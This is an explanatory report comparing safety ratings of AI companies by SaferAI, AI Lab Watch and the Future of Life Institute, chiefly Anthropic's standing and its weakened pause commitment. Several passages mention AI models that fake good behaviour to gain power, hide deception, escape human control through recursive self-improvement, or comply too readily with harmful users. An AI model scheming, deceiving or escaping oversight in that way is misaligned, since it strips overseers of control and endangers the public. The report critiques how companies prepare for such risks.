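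xAI replaced its draft safety framework in August 2025. The new one sets out five steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. SaferAI called this the best published risk model in any framework, and xAI's score for risk modelling rose from 1% to 31%. In the same revision, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and it lost points elsewhere in the rating as a result.

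These shifts largely cancelled out, and none of the five companies' overall scores moved by more than two points. A small change in an overall score is therefore poor evidence about a company. SaferAI's written reasons are more useful because they show whether the company changed its framework or SaferAI changed its mind.

Stelling and colleagues revised their study in 2026. They discuss the new Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published that February, but still score version 2.2 of the policy, from May 2025. Some older material remains in the revised study. For instance, G42's governance score is 38% in the results and 42% in the discussion. SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026, so the study is a better guide to the method than to where companies stand now.

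### Google DeepMind's research and its commitments

This method most clearly disadvantages Google DeepMind. It scored about 20% in both July 2025 and the study, slightly below Meta, although the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch both put it above Meta. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said in July 2025 that the company did good safety research but made few firm commitments in its policy.

SaferAI marks down discretionary wording, such as "we may consider" where a company could have written "we will". Google DeepMind's framework uses a lot of it, and the September 2025 revision added more. In the previous version, the company said it would update its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to use, by testing the model further and revising its view of the threats. In the new version, it "may" update the safety case if monitoring after release makes that necessary. Google DeepMind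 also removed the names of three internal councils that helped oversee risk, and referred to an "appropriate governance function". It scored 12% for risk governance in the study.

Google DeepMind's framework has strengths that its total score doesn't reflect. The company was the only one to cover all four of the main dangers SaferAI looks for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research. It also scored well for matching each model's protection against theft to how dangerous the model is.

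The cautious wording is defensible because nobody knows which protections will work on models that don't exist yet, and a company that promises a specific measure may later find a better one. Research also reduces risk whether or not a policy mentions it. But one of the main purposes of a framework is to let readers predict what Google DeepMind would do if a profitable model failed a safety test, and they can't predict that from research papers. The 20% score is good evidence that the company has avoided specific commitments, but much weaker evidence that its models are less safe than Meta's.

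### What a framework leaves out

A company may do more to manage risk than its written policy describes. SaferAI responds that it chose practices companies ought to document publicly, so a low score means that the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This is a fair judgment of the framework, but it doesn't show whether a company with a thin document has a thorough safety team. SaferAI must also judge which document to score. After Anthropic published a separate framework on legal compliance in December 2025, SaferAI kept scoring the Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive.

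Companies may also do less than they write. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a report on its safety tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing such results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and that the final version, published the following month, omitted those thresholds. Outsiders noticed both problems because the report was supposed to be public and the draft thresholds had been published. They would have much more trouble noticing that a company had skipped an internal review.

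SaferAI checks that a company has described a process but doesn't try to judge how well the process would work. A company could score well for defining a precise danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that a harmful model would pass. Meta's pause commitment has a similar weakness. SaferAI praised the company for clearly promising to stop development if its protections failed, but the promise applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta could continue development if a competitor's model could already do the same damage.

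New laws may make written commitments more reliable, but they also give companies a reason to write weaker ones. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own published framework. A company could reduce that risk by changing "will" to "may" in its framework, and SaferAI would then lower the company's score even if nothing else there had changed.

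## How did AI Lab Watch score companies, and why did it stop?

Zach Stein-Perlman did the research for AI Lab Watch alone. He tried to score what companies were actually doing, whereas SaferAI scores what they have promised to do. He published the first scorecard on 30 April 2024, replaced it in May 2025 and stopped maintaining it that September.

### The first scorecard and its critics

In 2024 Stein-Perlman scored how companies release models, assess risks, train models, guard them against theft and govern themselves. He also scored their alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. Each category contained several criteria with their own weights. In internal governance, for example, about 30% of the points were for whistleblower policies and about 20% were for not making staff sign agreements never to criticise the company. When a reader asked for a way to try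 other weights, Stein-Perlman posted a spreadsheet that anyone could copy and change.

Readers had many objections. One, from the Center for AI Safety, complained that the site claimed to cover extreme risks in general but focused on AI systems escaping human control. The site gave companies twice as many points for having someone work on how to supervise very capable models as for attacking their own models to find weaknesses, although outsiders can check more easily whether a company does the latter.

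Others asked how to score a precaution that isn't needed yet. Stein-Perlman gave points for checking customers' identities, but an early adviser to the project objected that such checks weren't worth doing while models posed little risk. Stein-Perlman agreed that a company should also get credit for showing it was ready to start them once its models became dangerous enough. The adviser then pointed out that a company might earn those points just by saying it would act. Anyone who rates preparations for future models has this problem, because a statement of intent is often the only public evidence.

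Security was even harder to score. In the discussion under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, a reader argued that Google protected its systems better than OpenAI and Anthropic did because it had much longer experience. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but couldn't find objective criteria, based on public information, that captured it. He had put disclaimers about this in several places on the site, but readers who skipped them would have seen security scores that he suspected were unfair to Google.

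People worried about AI were often accused of favouring Anthropic because they knew people there. One commenter thought the accusation had some merit, since many of them could not explain how Anthropic's practices differed from OpenAI's, and hoped the project would help change this.

### Seven categories in 2025

*New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) announced the new version in May 2025. The scorecard covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek. Visitors could click on a company, a category or a single score to read the evidence behind it.

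Stein-Perlman scored each company on every criterion, combined the criteria into a percentage for each category, and combined the categories into an overall score. He based the weights on how much each item currently mattered for safety and how much the available evidence revealed about it. An important practice could therefore get a modest weight if outsiders could see little of it. The table shows how Google DeepMind's scores produced its total of 21% in July 2025.

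| Category | What companies should do | Weight | Google DeepMind | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test models for dangerous abilities; prepare to check how they behave when the stakes are high | 27% | 29% | 7.8 |
| Scheming risk prevention | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour and undermine safety measures to gain power | 21% | 8% | 1.7 |
| Boosting safety research | Do and publish research on extreme risks; help outside researchers | 14% | 56% | 7.8 |
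| Misuse prevention | Prepare to stop customers from using models to cause a catastrophe | 12% | 4% | 0.5 |
| Preparing for extreme security | Get ready to protect models from the most capable state hackers | 12% | 5% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information on risks | Tell others about incidents, risks and models' abilities | 8% | 13% | 1.0 |
| Planning | Plan for dangerous abilities arriving soon and safety proving difficult | 6% | 26% | 1.6 |

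Google DeepMind was already doing a fair amount of testing and research, which together earned it about three quarters of its points but carried only 41% of the weight. It earned very few points for preparing for scheming models, catastrophic misuse or attacks by powerful states.

Those preparations counted for so much of the total because Stein-Perlman chose his criteria out of concern that future AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe. Unlike the Future of Life Institute's index, AI Lab Watch had no category for current harms, so a company could have greatly improved its handling of personal data without gaining a point.

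Because their aims differed, Stein-Perlman and SaferAI also emphasised different things about xAI's August 2025 safety framework. SaferAI praised its risk model, while Stein-Perlman titled his post on it "xAI's new safety framework is dreadful", according to the *AI Lab Watch* listing in the newsletter directory Reletter.

He also judged security plans by what future models would need. In another 2025 post he wrote that companies were planning only for level three or four on a five-level security scale, which he considered very inadequate for powerful AI. By that standard, even an experienced technology company like Microsoft scored 0% for its security preparations.

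### What lay behind the risk assessment scores

Risk assessment had the most weight. In this category, Stein-Perlman wanted companies to test models for dangerous abilities and to run uplift experiments, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
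| July 2025 | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Final version | 44% | 29% | 34% | 6% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

He examined the companies' tests in much more detail on a companion site, AI Safety Claims Analysis. He announced the site in *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* and described it as nearly the only analysis of such tests he knew of. There he asked whether a company's results supported its conclusion that a model was safe to release. He answered in June 2025 with AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

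The main problem was that companies published test results without explaining why they were reassuring. OpenAI reported four tests of its o3 model's biology knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The model matched or beat human experts on three, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI considered that test nearly too easy to be useful. OpenAI still concluded that its models could not yet give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, though they were close. It didn't explain how it reached that conclusion or what result would have changed it.

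Google DeepMind published scores for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on six sets of multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry, but no human scores to compare them with. Anthropic set thresholds for many of its biological risk tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant, and Stein-Perlman called at least two of them absurd.

The second problem was elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who withholds useful tools, or allows only one attempt, may conclude that a model can't do something that a determined user would soon get it to do. Stein-Perlman gave three examples:

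- On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 21% for one version of its Claude Sonnet model and 24% for the next. METR had got 51% out of the older version. The choice of tester made ten times as much difference as the choice of model.
- Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72.
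- Meta gave its models low marks on a set of hacking tests and inferred that they were far from dangerous. Other researchers let the models reason step by step and use tools, and the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%.

Some of this has innocent explanations. Anthropic had warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's because of differences in its internal systems, although Stein-Perlman thought it should have said more. He agreed that Meta's model wasn't dangerous, and objected only to the reasoning. He also admitted to cherry-picking bad examples, so they can't be used to judge how common such mistakes were. But they show that a company can run a test, publish the result and still leave outsiders unable to tell whether its model is dangerous.

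These findings help explain why even the leading companies scored well below 50%, and why Meta got almost nothing despite having published some tests. In May 2025 xAI wasn't testing for dangerous abilities. Its later rise to 6% probably reflects its first report on a model's safety, which it published in August.

Companies soon changed their argument. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025), Stein-Perlman reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now accepted that their best models might help extremists make biological weapons. These companies could no longer rely on their models being too weak to do harm, and had to show that their filters stop dangerous requests and that nobody can steal the models and run them without the filters. Stein-Perlman had planned to extend the companion site to cover such safeguards. Earlier that year, Stein-Perlman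 had argued that a low score on dangerous questions after safety training was not enough, because what matters is how much a skilled attacker can still get out of the model.

### Were the percentages worth having?

Stein-Perlman was openly uneasy about his scores. When he announced the 2025 version, he wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. On the site, he called the scores and weights largely judgment calls and wrote that he endorsed "the words more than the numbers".

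Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, asked why the site then had so many numbers and displayed them so prominently. Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed a lot of real information and were "much better than nothing". He knew of no better substitute, and no good way to make them less prominent without losing what made them useful. Oliver Habryka, who had helped design the site, added that without the numbers, visitors would face a huge amount of prose with no clue where the companies differed most.

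Another reader, Anders Lindström, liked the breakdown of each company's practices but thought it silly to base a score on guesswork. He asked what 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. A score of 100% presumably means that a company does everything on the list, but two companies can reach 37% by doing quite different things. OpenAI scored 37% for safety research that July, and the number alone didn't show what the company would have had to do to reach 50%.

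The weights matter far less than the judgments on individual criteria. If all seven categories had counted equally in July 2025, no company's overall score would have changed by more than about two points, and the only change in the order would have been a tie between Meta and xAI. The worry about false precision is justified for the individual judgments. One person's estimates can't distinguish Google DeepMind's 29% for risk assessment from OpenAI's 32%, though they can distinguish either from Meta's 1%. Visitors could click on a score to read the reasons for it.

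Stein-Perlman also published some research that he didn't score. One page on AI Lab Watch listed companies' safety commitments, and he considered it the best of the site's resources outside the scorecard. Another page covered lobbying. One of the project's last posts, *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), summarised that page and reported that every leading US developer opposed strong regulation to some degree. A reader had asked in 2024 for points based on how companies responded to legislation, but lobbying never became a separate category.

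### One person's project

Stein-Perlman wrote in a notice on the site that he was no longer maintaining it as of September 2025, and that he might return or hand it over to someone else. He gave no reason there. He later described his work as researching donation opportunities, and by 2026 he was helping to set priorities for philanthropy concerned with the long-term future.

He had been unsure about the project from the start. Its original goal involved getting public attention, but he realised weeks before the launch that it wouldn't get it, and he published the scorecard largely to find out whether to continue. The project was taking up most of his time. He asked for help finding an institution to house it, and he expected someone else to produce a simpler scorecard for a wider audience. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both published their first ratings before the end of 2024.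 These circumstances make his decision understandable, but we can only guess whether any of them caused it.

Because Stein-Perlman worked alone, he could be blunt, and he could revise a score as soon as a company published something new, without convening a panel. But unlike SaferAI, he had no second scorer to catch his mistakes, so he relied on readers to point them out. Nobody took over when he moved on, so his scores stopped changing, whereas the AI Safety Index has continued despite changes to its panel. His scores describe the companies as they were in September 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and before the companies released any of the models they now sell.

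## Where did Anthropic rank, and why were its grades still low?

Anthropic had the highest overall score in all four editions of the AI Safety Index, in SaferAI's July 2025 ratings and its later study of twelve companies, and in AI Lab Watch's 2025 scorecard. Its best results were a C+ in the index, 35% from SaferAI and 27% from AI Lab Watch.

The index panel gave Anthropic a C in December 2024 and a C+ in each of the three editions since. The table compares the companies' ratings, and a dash means the rater didn't score that company.

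| Company | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 | SaferAI, July 2025 | SaferAI study | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | 35% | 34% | 27% |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | 33% | 33% | 17% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | 20% | 20% | 21% |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | 22% | 21% | 5% |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | – | – | – |
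| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | – | – | – |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | 18% | 16% | 3% |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | – | – | 1% |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | – | – | – |
| Microsoft | – | – | – | 18% | 3% |

In the SaferAI study, Stelling and colleagues also scored G42 at 24%, Amazon at 18%, NVIDIA at 16%, Magic at 11%, Naver at 10% and Cohere at 8%. Anthropic's 34% is for the policy it replaced in February 2026.

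### How big was the lead?

Anthropic's lead varies a lot between ratings. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), Anthropic scored 2.64 and OpenAI 2.10, a gap of 0.54. The gap was 0.36 in December 2025 and 0.38 in July 2026, about one step on the letter scale, such as from a C+ to a B-. In July 2026, Anthropic led xAI by two full letter grades.

SaferAI put Anthropic only one or two percentage points ahead of OpenAI. That gap is too small to mean much, since either company could have changed the order by adding a few pages of reasoning to its policy. Both scored at least 11 points higher than the other large developers.

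Stein-Perlman scored Anthropic six points above Google DeepMind and ten above OpenAI. So all three raters ranked Anthropic first, but they disagreed about second place.

The raters also agreed that the top-ranked company still fell well short. In July 2025 SaferAI rated no company's risk management better than "weak". Semafor reported that AI companies were nowhere near having strong practices, including those that promote themselves on safety, such as Anthropic.

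### Five of the six grades in July 2026

The most recent index best shows what reviewers liked and disliked about Anthropic, because the Future of Life Institute published some of their reasons along with the domain grades.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
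| Current harms | B- | C | C | C- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Average of the letters | 2.55 | 2.10 | 1.95 | |

Anthropic's best grade was for information sharing. It was the only one of the nine companies to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a specification of how the models should behave. OpenAI published only a specification, and xAI only some of its prompts. Reviewers also regarded Anthropic's dealings with lawmakers as generally positive, but criticised OpenAI for opposing SB 53, California's AI safety law, and for its connection to a political fund called Leading the Future.

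Anthropic might find some of that credit harder to earn now. In October 2026 Mowshowitz discussed a leaked draft of an AI bill that Anthropic had written. He thought the bill would have overridden so much state law that it was "not clearly superior to passing nothing". The draft came too late for the panel to consider.

In **governance**, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Reviewers complained that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud had treated employees who spoke up in ways that were inconsistent with their policies or stated principles. Their examples included OpenAI's alleged firing of an employee, Ryan Beiermeister, and Meta's enforcement of an agreement not to criticise the company. The institute reported no such complaint about Anthropic, which probably explains much of the gap between Anthropic's B and OpenAI's C. Even the leaders' policies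 scored at or near zero on some steps after an employee makes a report, such as standards for investigating it.

Reviewers had mixed views of Anthropic's record on current harms. One praised its benchmark results and its "good hard red lines" on issues such as domestic surveillance. But the panel objected to its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that reportedly killed around 120 children during the US campaign against Iran. When an interviewer pressed Dario Amodei about the company's possible role, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the model. He maintained that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

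Anthropic still led this domain with a B-, partly because its rivals had serious problems of their own. Reviewers cited lawsuits that blame self-harm and deaths among users on products from OpenAI and from Google or a company linked to it. They gave xAI an F after people used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors. The panel weighed military work only for Anthropic, which may make the comparison somewhat unfair to it.

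Anthropic's **safety framework** was the most detailed of the five that companies had published. Reviewers credited it with clear definitions and tiers of risk, a named officer responsible for the policy, and outside reviews of the company's risk reports. They criticised it for using qualitative thresholds and for weakening the company's promise to pause unilaterally. One wrote that weakening the promise had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", presumably because other developers find it easier to weaken their promises once the leader has done so. The Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse that change, which it listed among the improvements it thinks companies could make with "relatively modest effort". Anthropic would surely dispute that the reversal would take so little effort, given its reasons for the change.

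For **risk assessment**, the panel gave Anthropic a C+, although one reviewer praised some of its tests. The complaints were mostly about the lack of outside checks on the results, and a reviewer noted "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". Anthropic had also not run an uplift experiment on the graded model, Claude Opus 4.7. No other company had run one on its graded model either, but in July 2025 Anthropic had earned credit for running the only such trials on biological risks.

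The grading sheet shows why outside checks matter. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.7 couldn't yet automate AI research, partly because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. It also relied on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they worked. That may well be a sensible way to judge, but an outsider can't repeat it. The model also solved 96% of the challenges in one standard hacking set, so that set can't show how much more dangerous the next model is. Anthropic acknowledged that the newest models had nearly exhausted tests of this kind.

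### Why existential safety got a D+

Anthropic's D+ for existential safety was the joint best grade in the domain. The domain covers a company's strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, its monitoring of the models it uses internally, its safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had "no explicit safety strategy". According to the Future of Life Institute, the three did better than the rest only because they had done more relevant research and given outside researchers more help.

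Several reviewers were alarmed that Anthropic and OpenAI were pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do more of the building. They thought this risked "an irreversible loss of control". One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate". A plan can be both, because each measure can be worth taking even if nobody should rely on all of them together to control a system more capable than its developers.

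Another reviewer explained the worry using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Anthropic has invested heavily in this research, but the reviewer made three objections to using it as the main safety strategy. The first was that "detection is not prevention," because researchers who find signs of deception inside a model still need a way to remove it. The second was that interpretability deals with most problems, when a single missed one could be enough. The third was that researchers who look only inside the model ignore where and how people use it.

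The panel was also sceptical of relying on alignment, meaning training models to do what people want. One reviewer said models had arguably been too compliant with their users in some of the worst harms so far, including suicides and cyberattacks.

The grade reflects whether Anthropic has a credible plan for controlling the systems it is building. David Krueger, one of the reviewers, called the industry's lack of progress on such plans "scandalous". A defender of Anthropic could reply that nobody knows how to control such systems, so the grade reflects the state of the science more than the company. This is partly right, and it may be impossible for any company to get an A at the moment, however careful it is. But the missing science is a good excuse only for a company that waits for it, and Anthropic is building these systems now.

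In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. However, the institute's staff noted that a pause would take effect only if several well-resourced companies, including ones in the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Neither company had defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

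Other raters had found the same weakness earlier, using different evidence. AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic 3% each for preventing scheming and for security preparations. Stelling and colleagues looked for measures against loss of control in companies' safety frameworks, and no company scored above 30%. They found that Anthropic intended to develop such measures but had not described how.

Without the D+, Anthropic's overall grade would have been only slightly better. Its grades in the other five domains average 2.80, a B-.

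### Less detail for more dangerous models

SaferAI's scores were low for a somewhat different reason. Anthropic described its current protections well but became vaguer about those it would need later.

SaferAI scored a policy that sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher numbers for more dangerous models. Anthropic described its ASL-2 security in detail, including measures for offices, staff and suppliers. For ASL-3 it mostly listed the results it wanted, and for ASL-4 it didn't define how much security would be enough. Its descriptions of safeguards against misuse also became less specific at higher levels. By the time the index panel graded Opus 4.7, Anthropic had concluded that the model needed protections at least as strong as ASL-3, so ASL-2, the level it had described most fully, was already too low for its newest models.

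A reasonable explanation is that a company can describe what it has built more precisely than what it hasn't. OpenAI's framework has the same weakness, with detailed security for its "High" level and very little for "Critical". But the higher levels matter most in a policy on catastrophic risk.

Anthropic also scored below 10% for setting a risk tolerance, because it never said clearly how much risk it would accept. It also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protections. Stelling and colleagues objected that such clauses tie a company's standard to what the rest of the industry does, regardless of the actual risk.

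### Where the lead comes from

Anthropic's lead in the index comes mainly from governance and information sharing. In a rough calculation from the published letter grades, Anthropic averages 2.55 across all six domains and OpenAI averages 2.10, a gap of 0.45. Without governance and information sharing, the averages are 2.25 and 1.98, and the gap shrinks to 0.27.

All of the remaining gap comes from current harms and safety frameworks. The two companies have the same letter grades in risk assessment and existential safety, the domains that most directly cover how dangerous their models are and whether anyone could control them.

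Anthropic's first place is still secure. OpenAI didn't get a higher letter grade than Anthropic in any domain. It led in risk assessment by a fraction of a grade, and a reader would have to count that fraction and give risk assessment far more weight than anything else to rank OpenAI first.

Anthropic's first place in SaferAI's study is much less secure, because it depends on the score for risk governance, which covers how a company organises responsibility for risk. Anthropic scored 49% and OpenAI 35%, partly because Anthropic was the only one of the twelve companies to document a position like that of an executive risk officer. In the other three dimensions, which cover identifying, measuring and treating risks, OpenAI averaged 33% and Anthropic 29%.

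Anthropic got more than three quarters of its points on AI Lab Watch from testing and safety research. It beat Google DeepMind 44% to 29% on risk assessment and 68% to 56% on research. Those leads were in work the companies were already doing, but Google DeepMind was slightly better prepared for several problems that more capable models would bring.

### Where Anthropic did not lead

Each of the three raters put another company ahead of Anthropic on something.

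| Rating | What the rater looked at | Leader | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index, July 2025 | Current harms | OpenAI, B | B- |
| Index, July 2026 | Risk assessment | OpenAI, C+ | C+, with a lower score |
| SaferAI, July 2025 | Risk identification | Meta, 33% | 28% |
| SaferAI, July 2025 | Risk analysis and evaluation | Meta, 36% | 26% |
| SaferAI study | Risk identification | OpenAI, 32% | 26% |
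| SaferAI study | Risk analysis and evaluation | OpenAI, 28% | 21% |
| SaferAI study | Security measures | Amazon, 74% | 40% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Planning | Google DeepMind, 26% | 14% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Scheming risk prevention | Google DeepMind, 8% | 3% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Preparing for extreme security | Google DeepMind, 5% | 3% |

Meta's lead in risk identification is probably the most surprising result, given that it finished far behind Anthropic in the other two ratings. In the breakdown that the Future of Life Institute reproduced, Meta got 90% for publishing risk models and Anthropic got 50%. Meta also defined its method more precisely and did more to have outsiders check the models. Anthropic scored higher on covering known risks, 30% to 13%, but not by enough to close the gap. Meta earned its lead with a well-written part of its policy, and the score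 is weak evidence of how carefully it tested its models.

Anthropic ranked last of the five companies in risk analysis and evaluation in July 2025, behind even xAI. In the later study, it tied with xAI and Google DeepMind at 21%. A customer relying on Anthropic's reputation would probably expect it to be better than xAI at defining how much risk is too much.

Some of the other differences are too small to matter. Stein-Perlman found almost nothing to credit in either company's security preparations, giving Google DeepMind 5% and Anthropic 3%. Google DeepMind had a larger lead on planning, 26% to 14%, but planning made up only 6% of the total, so this lead added less than one point to its overall score.

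### Does Anthropic deserve its reputation?

Three raters using different methods all ranked Anthropic first. Its lead over companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral is far too large to result from how the raters weighted their criteria. Its lead over OpenAI is moderate and is clearest in openness and governance.

In the index's section on risk assessment, the Future of Life Institute reported one reviewer's criticism of "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. The criticism was about AI companies in general, but it matters most for Anthropic because safety is such a large part of its reputation.

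The grades give this criticism some support. Anthropic and OpenAI received the same grades in the two domains closest to the largest risks, and on AI Lab Watch Anthropic scored 3% for preventing scheming and OpenAI scored 2%. Those scores don't support a claim that Anthropic is much more likely than OpenAI to keep control of a highly capable system.

A defender of the rankings might fairly say that the reviewer goes too far, because two inadequate plans can still differ in ways that matter. Suppose one company's plan left a 10% chance of catastrophe and another's left 8%. A panel should give both plans a terrible grade, but the lower risk would still be well worth having. No rater can measure risks that precisely, so matching grades of D+ don't show that two companies are equally dangerous. Governance and openness also have some bearing on the largest risks. If a company were losing control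 of a model, outsiders might first hear about it from an employee who felt safe enough to report it.

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a public statement that made a broader charge, accusing Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company warns could escape human control. The next day, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, raising more than $81 billion. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award, the leading prize in computer science.

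The number and standing of the signatories show that the concern is widespread, but a statement about one company can't show how it compares with the others. A company can be ahead of its competitors on safety and still do something that none of them should do. The index panel had made nearly the same accusation against both Anthropic and OpenAI in July, and still ranked Anthropic first.

The value of Anthropic's lead depends largely on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic looks great to people who think the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods. If they are right, better testing, more openness and a stronger safety culture could decide whether things go well. If the problems are much harder, he thinks the outlook is "rather grim for everyone", and which company ranked first would matter much less.

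## Did the grades change when Anthropic changed its policies and conduct?

Ratings are a useful check on reputation only if they change when a company's practice does. Anthropic has made three changes that test this. It made its safety policy less specific in October 2024, gave up its promise to pause unilaterally in February 2026, and built up military work that drew heavy criticism the same year. SaferAI cut Anthropic's score after the first change. The AI Safety Index panel objected strongly to the other two, but in July 2026 Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks was higher than a year earlier, and its grade for current harms was the same.

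### Vaguer thresholds in October 2024

In its first ratings, on 2 October 2024, SaferAI gave Anthropic 2.2 out of 5. Thirteen days later Anthropic replaced its original Responsible Scaling Policy with version 2.0, and SaferAI cut the score to 1.9, which moved Anthropic into the "weak" group.

SaferAI's main complaint was that Anthropic had replaced precise definitions with descriptions. Under the first policy, a model counted as showing early signs of being able to replicate itself if it succeeded on half of a listed set of tasks. In version 2.0, the test was instead whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. An outsider can compare a success rate with a threshold, but mostly has to take the company's word on whether a model can do a researcher's job. Anthropic also set out what its protections should achieve but gave few details of what it would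 do. SaferAI thought the company was asking the public to trust it.

A commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, was more worried about who would decide whether to release a model. Employees would now design tests as they went along and report the results to the chief executive, who has strong commercial reasons to release the model.

Anthropic considered the revision an improvement. In its announcement, reposted as *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company promised a "more flexible and nuanced approach" and kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It also added new capability thresholds and refined how it judged whether its safeguards were good enough.

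Flexibility has some merit, since a fixed list of tasks soon goes out of date. But Anthropic later admitted that its preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and that it sometimes couldn't tell whether a model had passed one. That is a good reason not to rely on a single test score. It also supports SaferAI's complaint, because nobody else can hold the company to a threshold if the company can't tell whether a model has crossed it. The downgrade seems fair as a judgment on how firmly Anthropic had committed itself.

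### The lower score in July 2025

SaferAI gave Anthropic 35% in July 2025, which looks like a further fall. Converted crudely to percentages, the original 2.2 out of 5 is 44% and the revised 1.9 is 38%. By that measure, six points of the nine-point drop had already happened in October 2024, which leaves only three to explain.

The new method could easily account for those three. SaferAI had stopped counting research papers and reports on new models, and it now scored a new list of criteria. Anthropic's policy had changed much less. Anthropic lists only two updates between October 2024 and July 2025, versions 2.1 and 2.2. Google DeepMind also scored lower than in 2024, and it too publishes a lot of safety research that no longer earned credit. Without scores for one policy under both methods, nobody can say how much the method contributed, but the 35% is very weak evidence that Anthropic got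 worse after October 2024.

### Anthropic gives up the unilateral pause

The change in February 2026 was much bigger. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic had committed under the old policy to pausing development if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. According to the Future of Life Institute, version 3.0 replaced that commitment with a "consideration" of pausing that depends on what competitors do. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* treated the old promise as the core of the policy, as many people did.

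In announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change:

- It couldn't prove that its models were dangerous enough to justify action by the whole industry. They passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results.
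- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate favoured competitiveness and growth over safety rules.
- Some of the protections it would need for later models might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the later protections so loosely that it could easily comply. It decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

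The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite went further in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. They pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. But they conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that it was more than an impression, because Anthropic employees had told the commenter more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

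If the employee is right, the old promise was always weaker than it looked, and raters should have marked it down long before 2026. If the commenter is right, the company withdrew something that people had reasonably relied on. In either case, it's hard to see why the new policy's pause commitment should earn more credit than the old one's. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz praised the company for breaking the commitment openly rather than changing it quietly just before a release, but even he thought Anthropic was now "basically giving up on hard commitments".

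### A better grade for a policy the panel criticised

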